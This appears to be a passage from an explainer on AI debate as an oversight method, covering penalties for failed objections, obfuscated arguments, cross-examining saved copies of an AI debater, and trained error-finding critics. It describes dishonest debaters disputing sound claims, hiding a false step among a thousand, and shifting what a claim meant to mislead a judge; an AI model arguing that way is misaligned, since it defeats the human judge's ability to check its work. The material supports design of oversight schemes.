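A dishonest debater could dispute everything, so the designer might penalise failed objections. If a successful objection earns one point and a failed one loses one, Bob expects to gain by disputing a claim he thinks is more than 50% likely to be false. If a failed objection loses nine points, he needs to be more than 90% sure.

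Obfuscated arguments defeat this rule. If one step in 1,000 is false and Bob doesn't know which, each step is 99.9% likely to be right, so he accepts them all and appears to have accepted the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate avoids this by having him give probabilities instead.

Cross-examination, in the courtroom sense, lets Bob ask questions that Alice must answer. This can make Alice, rather than Bob, spend words clarifying her vague claims. Bob may need only ten words to ask where her evidence comes from, while she needs 75 to answer. But a dishonest Bob can waste an honest Alice's space in the same way, so questions need a limit or a charge too.

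Alice might also change what she says she meant once she sees where Bob's questions lead. If Alice is an AI, the designer can put the question to a copy of her saved when she made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. This helps expose shifting definitions and contradictions, but it can't find errors that Alice doesn't know about.

A designer could also train a separate critic whose only task is to find errors. The designer could plant errors and score the critic on whether it finds them. But people can plant only the kinds of errors they know how to make, and a critic that finds those may miss others.

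The critic would save the judge time even if most of its alarms were false. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is false, and the critic flags 90% of false claims and 1% of true ones. The judge would then check about 11 claims instead of 1,000. About ten of those 11 would be true, and the judge would miss the false claim 10% of the time.

An opponent has a stronger motive than a neutral critic to find errors, but also gains by attacking sound claims. Reviewers who competed with the authors they judged behaved similarly, and when there are only two debaters, each gains directly from the other's loss. In Truebit, the last step of a dispute exposes a false accusation and the challenger pays for the dispute, but in an open-ended debate the accusation might persuade the judge.

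Rewarding debaters for defeating each other doesn't guarantee independent checking either, because two copies of one model may share a blind spot, as AI reviewers can. A critic built from a different model might catch what both missed. The designer could reward that critic for accuracy rather than for defeating one side, but only on questions where the designer can verify its objections.
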